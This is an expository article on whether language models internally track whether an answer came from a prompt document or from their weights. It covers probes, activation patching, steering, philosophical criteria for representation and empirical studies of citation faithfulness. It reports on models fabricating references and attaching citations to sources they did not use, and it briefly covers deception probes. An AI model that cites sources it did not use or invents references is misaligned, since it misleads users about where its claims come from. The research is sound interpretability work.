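# Whether language models hold internal representations of sources and citation processes

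## What does it mean to ask whether a language model has sources?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its answers to questions often include references to sources, such as a bracketed number, a link, a book title, or a remark that the information is in the attached document. Human writers use such references to show where a statement came from. Whether a model's references also show this depends on what happens inside the model while it writes. The model could keep some internal trace of where an answer came from and use it when citing, or it could produce citations only because text of that kind usually contains them.

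### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. It takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the computation again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard design, the transformer, as a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation, and most research on sources inside models consists of measuring or editing activations.

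Two kinds of component do the work in a layer. Attention moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads side by side, and each head computes three smaller vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current token, $q_i$, with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point, and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

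Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key vector, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the current token. If the query matches an earlier token's key well, much of that token's value reaches the current position.

The other component, a feed-forward network, works on one token's vector at a time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as the main place where a model recalls facts. When the vector strongly indicates the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, fixed numbers in the network add the information that the bridge is in San Francisco. There is good evidence that this recall happens at the tokens that name the subject. On that account, a model that reads "The capital of Uganda is" recalls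 facts about Uganda at the token "Uganda", and attention carries the relevant ones to the last token, "is".

Those fixed numbers are the model's weights. During training, a program runs the model on a huge amount of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and no list of the training documents comes with them.

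Activations, by contrast, are computed anew in every conversation. Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, rather than computing them again. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context or Knowledge* that the same question produces different keys and values depending on which document came before it. Two conversations with the same question and answer, word for word, can therefore have different caches.

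### Three routes from a source to an answer

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion weights, for the capital of Uganda. They included a one-line document in the prompt: "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They also told the model to use the document and cite it if it was relevant. Here the answer can come from the context, which is the text in the model's prompt. Commercial systems do the same thing on a larger scale through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

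Without the document, a model can still answer "Kampala" from parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights alone. Whether it can state a fact may depend on how the prompt is worded, unlike looking up an entry in an encyclopedia. In one experiment in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model learned capitals from lines of the form "The capital of X is". It then produced the right city 99% of the time when given the opening "So the capital of X is", but only 4% of the time when given "X's capital is". This effect is presumably hard to notice in everyday use because a fact as common as Uganda's capital appears in training text in many phrasings.

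Now suppose the user asks for a book that supports the answer. With no document in the context, the model writes an author, a title and a year for a history of Uganda. It generates this reference from its weights token by token, just as it generated "Kampala". The book may be real, or the reference may be fabricated, meaning that the work does not exist or that some of the details are invented. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes a course in which chemistry students had to check every reference a chatbot offered for this reason. Even if the book exists and names Kampala as the capital, nothing shows that the answer came from it. The model may have learned the fact from thousands of other pages instead.

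The routes are hard to tell apart from the output, because "Kampala" looks the same whichever one produced it. Researchers therefore often use a document that contradicts what is stored in the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) puts a wrong city in the prompt and counts an answer as memorised if the model favours the true capital, and as taken from the context if it favours the wrong one. Removing a document is a less certain test, because a document the model remembers can still shape the answer through the weights. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), replacing a closely related paper in the prompt cut hedging in the answers of six systems by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the paper, but by only 14 when it did.

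### Source, relevance, reliability and citation

In ordinary use, a source is whatever a statement came from. In *Don't Trust AI to Cite Its Sources*, part of a LibreTexts online writing textbook, Anna Mills and Maha Bali tell students that naming a source credits the person who developed an idea and lets readers take that person's position and experience into account.

For a language model, the source of a statement may be a document in the prompt, a document in the training data, or the model's parametric knowledge as a whole. "Source" still has a causal meaning here. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) surveys methods outsiders use to trace a model's output, and formalises the source as the part of the training texts, or of the supplied documents, whose alteration would most change the probability of the output. An engineer with the training data and enough computing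 power can try to estimate which part that is, but that doesn't imply that the model itself contains the information.

Relevance is a relation between a document and a question, and it does not depend on whether the document is true, as the test documents of Afendulev and colleagues show. For a question about the capital of France, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" is true but irrelevant, and "The capital of France is Tokyo" is relevant but false. Reliability is a property of the source, roughly how far one can trust it to be right. If a government gazetteer and an anonymous forum post contain the same sentence about Kampala, they are equally relevant to a question about Kampala, but most people would rather rely on the gazetteer.

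Readers usually infer from a citation that the cited source supports the statement and that the writer got the statement from it, but one can be true without the other. A citation is correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used that source to produce the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also require a faithful citation to be correct. They define a citation of document $a$ for statement $s$ as faithful if $a$ was among the retrieved documents, supports $s$, and had a causal effect on $s$.

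In an example adapted from Wallat and colleagues, a model has a one-line document in its prompt saying that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. It answers "Kampala" and cites the document. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the name from the document. If the name came from the weights and the model attached the citation because the document happened to agree, the citation is unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't detect the difference by checking the source. Checking would reveal a fault only if the cited page didn't support the answer, such as a page about Kampala's nightlife that never mentions that the city is the capital.

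A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to verify a fact. Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot easily judge the document. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that seems to confirm it. Faithfulness also matters when the document is supposed to correct outdated information in the weights. Some products do not attempt it. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* (2026) describes a "Double Check" tool in Google's Gemini whose links came from Google search results. Those links helped to test the answer but did not show how the chatbot had reached it.

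The terms vary between papers. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" for answers whose citations don't support their claims. Wallat and colleagues would call this a failure of correctness.

### The dispute

One view is that a language model cannot access its training texts, so its statements about sources are imitation. The other is that a model's activations contain traces of where an answer came from, and that these traces affect what the model does.

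Mills and Bali make the sceptical case to students. A trained system is a very large formula, and running the formula forward does not reveal which human writings set its numbers. A chatbot asked for its source will therefore guess, and the guess can sound plausible and be wrong. In one case, they asked ChatGPT about "Intentionally Equitable Hospitality", an idea from education that Bali developed with others. ChatGPT named Kimberlé Crenshaw as its source, but Crenshaw, a scholar known for the concept of intersectionality, has not written about the idea. The tests date from around 2024 and the chatbots have changed since, but the argument depends on how training works, which has not changed. The argument also fits a broader position that Beckmann and Queloz call deflationary, which holds that language models match statistical patterns in text and grasp nothing beneath them. Beckmann and Queloz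 reply that we can infer little about what a model does internally from the fact that it was trained to predict the next token.

The evidence on the other side comes from inside open models. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found that a simple classifier can usually predict from the activations whether an answer came from the context or from the weights. Afendulev and colleagues edited the internal state by copying the cached keys and values of a question and its answer from one conversation into another with the same wording. The model's report of where the answer came from changed to match the copied state.

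The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of sources. The sceptical argument is strongest for training documents, whereas these two experiments concern the coarser distinction between a document in the prompt and the weights. A model could keep a usable trace of that distinction without any record of which web page taught it about Kampala. But the two sides also disagree directly. Mills and Bali tell students that a chatbot lacks access to its own internal workings and so can only guess at its sources. If state left over from answering determines the source report, the report is not a guess, at least in the simple factual setting that Afendulev and colleagues tested. It remains unclear what role such a trace must play before it counts as a representation of a source.

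### Probes, patching and steering

Three techniques supply nearly all the internal evidence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for sources, a researcher runs the model on many questions, some answered from a document and some from memory, and saves an activation vector $h$ from each run, for instance at the first token of the answer. The probe then learns a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

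$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for one group and near 0 for the other, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test is whether this works on runs the probe has not seen. Researchers often score it by AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. An AUC of 0.9 means that, if one picks a run at random from each group, the probe ranks the pair the right way round nine times in ten.

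A high probe score shows that the information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it, or even that the probe has found the intended property. For example, if every run with a document also had a longer prompt, a probe could score well by detecting prompt length.

Activation patching tests for use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure: choose two prompts that differ in one respect, save the activations from the first run, then run the second prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones. In the Uganda case, one prompt contains the relevant document and the model cites it; the other contains an irrelevant document and the model does not. If copying a single activation from the citing run makes a citation more likely in the other, that activation carries something that matters for citing.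 van Dort and Heuss measure the effect as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. "Clean" refers to the run with the relevant document and "corrupted" to the run with the irrelevant one. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 that it restored the behaviour completely.

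Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If a model cites only when two internal conditions both hold, restoring one has no effect while the other is missing, but breaking either one stops the citation. A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore easily miss part of the mechanism. Patching also cannot reveal the effect of anything the two prompts have in common.

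Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. The usual recipe averages the activations in each of two conditions and subtracts:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{document}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. Beckmann and Queloz recount a well-known demonstration of a closely related method. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and held its activation at ten times the normal maximum. In reply to a question about its physical form, the model then generated text describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

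A hard enough push in any direction may disturb a model, so careful studies compare the result with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions. Even then, the label on the direction can be wrong. Afendulev and colleagues built their direction by contrasting runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. Those runs differ in whether the model used the document, but also in whether the document contained the answer, and they say their contrast cannot separate the two.

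## What evidence would show that a model represents a source?

Machine-learning papers often call any activation a representation. In that sense, a model that has read a document trivially represents it, since some of the model's activations depend on the document's text. The question about sources needs a stricter sense, in which a representation helps to explain what the model does. For example, an internal state that marks an answer as taken from a document explains the citation if the model cites the document because of that state, but not if the state merely accompanies such answers.

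### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) turned conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for language models. The tests apply to a pattern of activations, meaning the vectors that one part of a model produces across all the inputs of a task. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform the task, and if the activation for a particular input could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

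For sources, the property $Z$ might have two values, "the answer came from the document" and "the answer came from memory". The information that the activations $h$ carry about it is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the source before one looks at the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the answers came from each source, $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe's average loss on new inputs sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well is enough to show that the information is there. A probe that does badly settles little, because a different probe might have done better.

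Testing whether a model uses a property $Z$ requires editing the activation so that probes for $Z$ become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. If the model uses $Z$, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If an edit that removes information about singular and plural leaves the two words at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to 99% "was", the edit has changed something else, because "was" is still singular. Similarly, removing information about the source should leave a model undecided about whether to cite the document. If the edit turns the answer into gibberish, the result doesn't show that the model was using information about the source.

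Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the internal state thought to be wrong and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. An internal state may have marked "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing that state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The same test could apply to a model that recalls "Kampala" from its weights but cites the document anyway. If an internal state marks the answer as coming from the document, and pushing it towards "memory" removes the citation, then the state was wrong and caused the unfaithful citation. A model with no representation of sources could write the same citation, but it would have no such state to correct.

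### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps criteria similar to the first two and drops the third. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

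Yetman argues that the third criterion relies on too simple a link between accuracy and success. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if he lines up the compass the wrong way round, while one whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine by staying on them. Misrepresentation alone therefore does not explain failure, and Yetman sees no reason to include the criterion in a test for representation.

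The examples do show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but Harding's criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, and the highway map is wrong about the side streets. The possibility of error also matters for sources. Suppose a state is active whenever the document contains the answer. It will be active both when the model takes the answer from the document and when the model recalls the answer and the document happens to agree. We could describe the state as a flawless detector of agreement, or as a detector of the answer's source that is wrong in the second case. The correlation fits both descriptions equally well, so we have to look at what the model does with the state to choose between them.

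Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other, and a representation should be similarly general. By that standard, a state that represents the source of an answer should affect both the citation the model attaches and its reply when a user asks where the answer came from. A state that affects only where the model puts citation brackets would be a weaker candidate.

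### Weaker and stronger senses

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists often mean different things by "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A state cannot misrepresent anything at this level, because if a brain region responds equally to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, it represents "faces or outlets".

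Level 2 requires information that is useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a simple linear classifier cannot extract it until later parts of the visual system have processed those signals. Successful linear probes usually count as Level 2 evidence. Level 3 requires the system to use the state, and establishing that takes causal evidence.

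Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits different purposes. An engineer who wants to flag answers that did not come from the supplied document can attach a probe to the model. This requires only Level 2, because it does not matter whether the model itself uses the information. Explaining why the model cites a document requires Level 3.

Even causal evidence can leave open what a state represents. A region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving things and controls the frog's attempts to catch prey. Neuroscientists have known this for decades but still debate whether the region represents food or small moving objects. Afendulev and colleagues' steering direction is ambiguous in the same way.

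Some philosophers doubt that the field is justified in using "representation" in the stronger sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarities between the internal states of different models do not establish what those states represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) classes Harding's approach as information-based and notes that rival theories of what gives a state its content could suggest different tests. Belief is more demanding than representation, and Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, also test for coherence and for uniformity across domains. A model could represent the source of an answer without meeting the standard for belief.

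### Why a successful probe is not enough

Besides prompt length, a probe may pick up other cues instead of the intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting the identity of each word. In experiments on sources, the obvious risk is word overlap, because an answer taken from a document tends to reuse its words. A probe for relevance can also succeed by detecting which document comes first in the prompt, if the relevant document is always first.

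Probes for truth and deception have run into this problem. Yetman recounts a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes separated true from false statements with 72% to 97% accuracy. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy dropped sharply, sometimes to below chance. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on honest texts that looked superficially deceptive, and the probes often flagged harmless sarcasm or recitation as deceptive.

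A probe may also compute the information it is meant to detect. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A probe could predict the state of every square from the model's activations, which suggested that the model represents the board. But perhaps the activations record only the moves, and the probe learned the rules of Othello during training. Similarly, a powerful probe might infer the source by comparing the document's text with the answer, even though the model never makes that comparison.

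Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in all sentences. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

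$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points, which makes its success on the real task better evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task of predicting random tags can be trivial and unlike natural language, since the best way to solve it is pure memorisation.

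Random labels of this kind do not reveal whether a probe relies on a correlated cue. A probe that reads word overlap has not memorised its labels, so it can be highly selective and still be wrongly described as detecting sources. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the method to control for one known cue, position. Its probes predicted which activations from a chain of reasoning would help a model to solve a task when patched in, and activations from early in the chain helped more often. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had picked up more than position. A study of sources could likewise shuffle labels among answers with equal word overlap.

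Testing a probe on a new domain also rules out some shortcuts, but not word overlap. A probe trained on questions about capitals can't rely on place names when it is tested on drug interactions, but answers about drugs still reuse words from the documents they come from. To control for this, a researcher can choose documents and answers so that overlap is the same whether the answer came from the document or from memory. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a statistical alternative that measures how much the activations add to what a baseline already predicts.

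None of these remedies shows that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations may contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing later in the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected those predictions.

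A more recent experiment found a similar gap inside a single probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations into thousands of component features. They then removed some of the features that a truth probe relied on and checked whether the model's true-or-false answers changed. Removing features to which the model's output was also sensitive flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features that mattered most to the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but they were a poor guide to what drove those answers.

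Interventions that change nothing are also hard to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reported one such result and concluded that the edit had probably removed too little information to make a difference. Yetman adds that a model may have two mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Disabling one then has no visible effect, even though both were active.

### A worked example

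The following experiment and its numbers are invented. A researcher collects 200 answers from a model, each with a document in the prompt. In 100 runs, the model takes the answer from the document, and changing the document changes the answer. In the other 100, it answers from memory, and changing the document makes no difference. A linear probe, always tested on answers left out of its training, sorts 95% of the answers correctly. A baseline classifier given only the share of the answer's words that appear in the document sorts 93% correctly.

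The probe scores above the 50% expected by chance, which shows that the activations carry information about the source. But it beats the baseline by only four answers, so all of that information could be word overlap. For example, the probe alone might be right on eight answers and the baseline alone on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

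The researcher therefore collects 200 new runs with equal overlap in the two groups. Some remembered answers now come with documents that repeat their words without answering the question, such as the page about Kampala's nightlife. Some documents that do supply the answer phrase it differently. The baseline falls to 50%. The probe might stay at 88%, or it might fall to about 52%, which would mean it had been detecting overlap.

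The next test is patching. In the 100 new runs answered from memory, the model cites the document 10 times. The researcher copies the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction from document runs into these memory runs. An equally large patch in a random direction leaves the number of citations at about 10. The patch along the probe's direction might raise it to 70 or also leave it at 10.

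| Probe on matched runs | Citations rise from 10 to 70 | Citations stay at about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | The model probably uses information about the source when it cites. | The information is present, but there is no evidence that the model uses it to cite. |
| 52% | The model probably uses word overlap, or something close to it, when it cites. | The original probe read overlap, and there is no evidence that overlap affects citing. |

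A researcher who gets a 52% score and then a successful patch could easily misreport the result. Pushing along the direction labeled "source" produces citations, but the model is citing whatever resembles its answer. An 88% score could still reflect some other cue that the researcher did not match. If the citations stay at 10 after the patch, the model may still use the information through a second route, or in layers that the patch did not reach.

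To test for misrepresentation, the researcher examines the 10 memory runs in which the model cited the document without any patch. Suppose the probe classifies eight of them as "document", and moving the activation towards "memory" removes most of those citations. If the probe had also passed the matched test, this would be good evidence that the model had misrepresented the source. The probe's errors alone would not be enough, because the probe is a separate classifier and can make mistakes that the model does not.

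### Carrying out a procedure and representing it

A model might represent a source, carry out a citing procedure, or represent that procedure. These claims need different evidence, though people often confuse them. A model that puts "[1]" after every sentence carries out a citing procedure without needing any information about where its answers came from. Another model might keep an accurate internal trace of its sources and never cite anything.

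A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The strip's shape depends on the temperature and controls the heating, so on a generous view it represents the temperature. But nothing in the device represents regulation. Its behavior matches the rule "turn on the heating when the room is too cold", but that rule is in an engineer's description of the thermostat, not in the thermostat itself.

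Yetman draws the same distinction between acting in conformity with a rule and acting because one represents it. In Yetman's example, Maha has to drive from work to collect the children from school, and has never made that trip before. Always turning right happens to lead to the school, and Maha might turn right purely out of habit, without representing any such rule. Someone who knows only that Maha arrived cannot tell whether a map, a rule or a habit was responsible.

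Looking inside a model can show which procedure it carries out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from explanations that also match its internal steps. Patching experiments on citation aim for the second kind. If they succeed, researchers can describe how the model gets from a document to a citation, but the model itself may not contain that description.

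To show that a model represents a citation procedure, one could apply Harding's criteria with the procedure as the property. The model's activations would have to distinguish, say, "cite every relevant document" from "cite only the first document", even when both lead to the same citation. Editing those activations should switch the model from one procedure to the other on new documents. These tests alone would be too easy to pass, because a thermostat with a switch for heating and cooling has a comparable state. If the prompt spells out the procedure, the activations might reflect only the wording of the instruction.

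Yetman's demand for robust behaviour suggests that the same state should also affect how the model predicts its own citations for an unfamiliar document, whether it detects that someone else's text breaks the rule, and how it describes the rule when asked. A single edit to the state should change all three. It should also be possible for the state to misrepresent how the model cites. For instance, the state might correspond to citing by relevance when patching shows that the model cites by position. The model's description of its method would then match the state and be wrong. A correct description alone would be much weaker evidence, since training text is full of explanations of how to cite.

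## Does a model track whether its answer came from the prompt or from memory?

The broadest distinction a model could draw between its sources is between its prompt and its weights. This is also the easiest distinction to study, because researchers control the prompt and can check what a model produces without it. Several groups have trained probes for this distinction and report high scores, but it is much less clear what the probes detect.

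### Probes trained on contradictions

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that contradicted their memory. They first asked four open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to complete simple facts, and treated each completion as the model's parametric knowledge, whether or not it was true. They then placed a false statement before the same query. Given "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by", one model answered "Amazon", which they labelled as coming from memory. When the false statement put the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Lyon, another model answered "Lyon", which they labelled as coming from the context. They discarded answers that matched neither the model's original completion nor the false statement.

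Tighidet and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the label from activations inside the prompt, before the model answered. They trained the probes on some types of fact and tested them on others. The best probe, which used activations from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the end of the phrase that names the relation (here "is owned by"), was right 87% of the time. Probes on the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, as expected, because the contradiction comes later. The models rarely answered from memory, so only about 2,000 balanced prompts were left per model. Some scores varied when that sample was redrawn, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

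In all of these prompts, the context contradicts what the model learned in training. The probe therefore learns to predict which of the two the model will follow, and it could score well by detecting anything that makes an answer from memory more likely. For most of the models, answers from memory tended to concern subjects that are common in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, so a probe could rely on how familiar the subject is. The first-token control doesn't rule this out, because a model that has processed only the first token of "Goodreads" cannot yet identify the company.

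Probes can also detect a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions with passages that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. Accuracy at detecting the contradiction began to rise at about layer 8 and peaked at roughly 90% around layers 13 and 14. Using only the contradictory passages, they then trained probes to predict which answer the model would give, and these were most accurate at about layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The order of the peaks is consistent with this, but probes alone can't show that the later signal depends on the earlier one.

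In ordinary use, a retrieved document often agrees with what the model learned in training, or covers something the model never learned. In those cases, a probe trained on contradictions between the prompt and memory may have no signal to detect.

### Training without contradictions

Brink and colleagues avoided the problem by making sure only one source could supply each answer. They built their dataset, AttriWiki, from a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4o-mini to select up to three names from each passage. They then tested whether the model under study could produce each name without the passage, using three differently worded prompts, and counted the name as known if the model succeeded on at least one.

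Suppose a passage about Uganda mentions Kampala and a small village. The model passes the test for Kampala, so GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of Kampala and adds a cue such as "The capital is called", which the model can complete only from memory. The model fails the test for the village, so the village's name stays in the text and the model has to read it there. GPT-4o-mini removes some other name from this second version so that the deletion doesn't reveal the label. The procedure yielded 24,000 to 27,000 prompts for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

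Brink and colleagues scored their probes by Macro-F1, the average over the two classes of

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's labels for a class that are right, and $R$ is the share of that class's members that the probe finds. A linear probe on a weighted blend of all layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A small neural network did slightly better, with a maximum of 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gives away part of the label, but far from all of it.

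The probe also transferred to two existing sets of questions, with accuracy ranging from 92% to over 99%. SQuAD questions come with a paragraph that contains the answer, and Brink and colleagues kept only those that the model could not answer without it. WebQuestions has no paragraphs. Because a probe that merely detected a paragraph in the prompt would also score well on both sets, they paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it does more than detect a paragraph.

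They also found that the model made more mistakes when it appeared to use the wrong source. When the paragraph was unrelated and the question called for memory, answers that the probe traced to the context had an error rate up to about 70% higher than the others. When the question called for the paragraph, relying on memory raised the error rate by about 30%. Many answers were wrong even though the model had apparently used the right source, so a probe could flag some risky answers but could not replace checking them.

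### Available or used?

AttriWiki removes the contradiction but introduces another confound. The answer appears in its context prompts but not in its memory prompts, so a probe could learn to detect whether the answer is in the prompt without detecting where the model got it.

In another test by Brink and colleagues, the paragraph contained the right answer word for word, but in an unrelated context. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the small neural network's to 54%, close to guessing. Overlap between the answer and the prompt therefore explains part of the high scores, especially the network's. The linear probe evidently detects something besides overlap, but that could still be whether the paragraph answers the question.

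They also ran the AttriWiki probe on the kind of contradictory prompts that Tighidet and colleagues had used. Every such prompt contains an answer, so the probe can't distinguish the two classes by whether an answer is available. It scored 0.77 to 0.81, against 0.64 to 0.76 for probes trained on the contradictions themselves. This is the best evidence that it detects more than availability. But the probe reads the activation at the first token of the answer, when an answer taken from the context has begun to repeat a word of the prompt and a remembered answer has not, so overlap could be helping again. The scores also varied widely by topic. On facts about companies and products, which AttriWiki barely covers, the probe scored only 0.37 in Mistral-7B.

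When the model could have taken the answer from either the prompt or memory, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the prompt. A probe that only detected whether the model knew the fact would have attributed them to memory. However, the test does not show which source the model actually used, so the probe's accuracy here is unknown.

Editing the document can show whether an answer came from it or from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number or date that also appeared in the retrieved passages, changed the value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from the context if the model switched to the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory.

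Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without any passages, 191 (87%) followed the edit. The AttriWiki probe assigned the same share of answers to the context when both sources were available. The match is encouraging, but the questions differ, and a probe can get the overall proportion right while mislabelling individual answers.

Claims of this kind are hard to sort without examining the model's internals. When the passages were in the prompt, the probability a model gave its answer separated the two groups no better than chance. Comparing its predictions with and without the passages worked better (average AUC 0.79), but Abbas and colleagues conclude that this measures what the model knew, not what it used. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found the same difficulty with four methods that score how much each part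 of a prompt contributes to an answer. If deleting a passage has little effect on the answer, the passage may be irrelevant, or the model may already have its content in its weights.

Abbas and colleagues did not probe activations. Running the AttriWiki probe on their claims would be a direct test, because the answer is available in every case and only its use varies.

Even then, the edits would be an imperfect measure of where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues traced 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims to memory when they shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, but 16.3% when they shifted them by 120 to 200 years. An implausible date may cause a model to answer from memory even if it had taken the original date from the passage.

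### Two documents that disagree

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) paired each question with two documents in the prompt that gave incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the year of the first Pokémon game. Both answers were always available, so availability cannot explain any difference between the cases. Their main model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is small enough that memory played little part. In 1,131 of 1,386 usable cases, it could not produce either answer without the documents. If the model has neither answer in its weights, it must have taken the one it gives from a document.

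They applied the usual steering method to activations at the answer tokens, building a direction that contrasts answers that follow the second document with those that follow the first. At layer 13, this direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.994 on held-out questions. The first document always contained the true answer in the original data, so they swapped the documents to check whether the direction tracked truth. The AUC was 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 in the swapped order, and the sign of the signal matched the chosen document's position in the prompt. The direction seems to encode something like "from the second document", whether or not that document is right.

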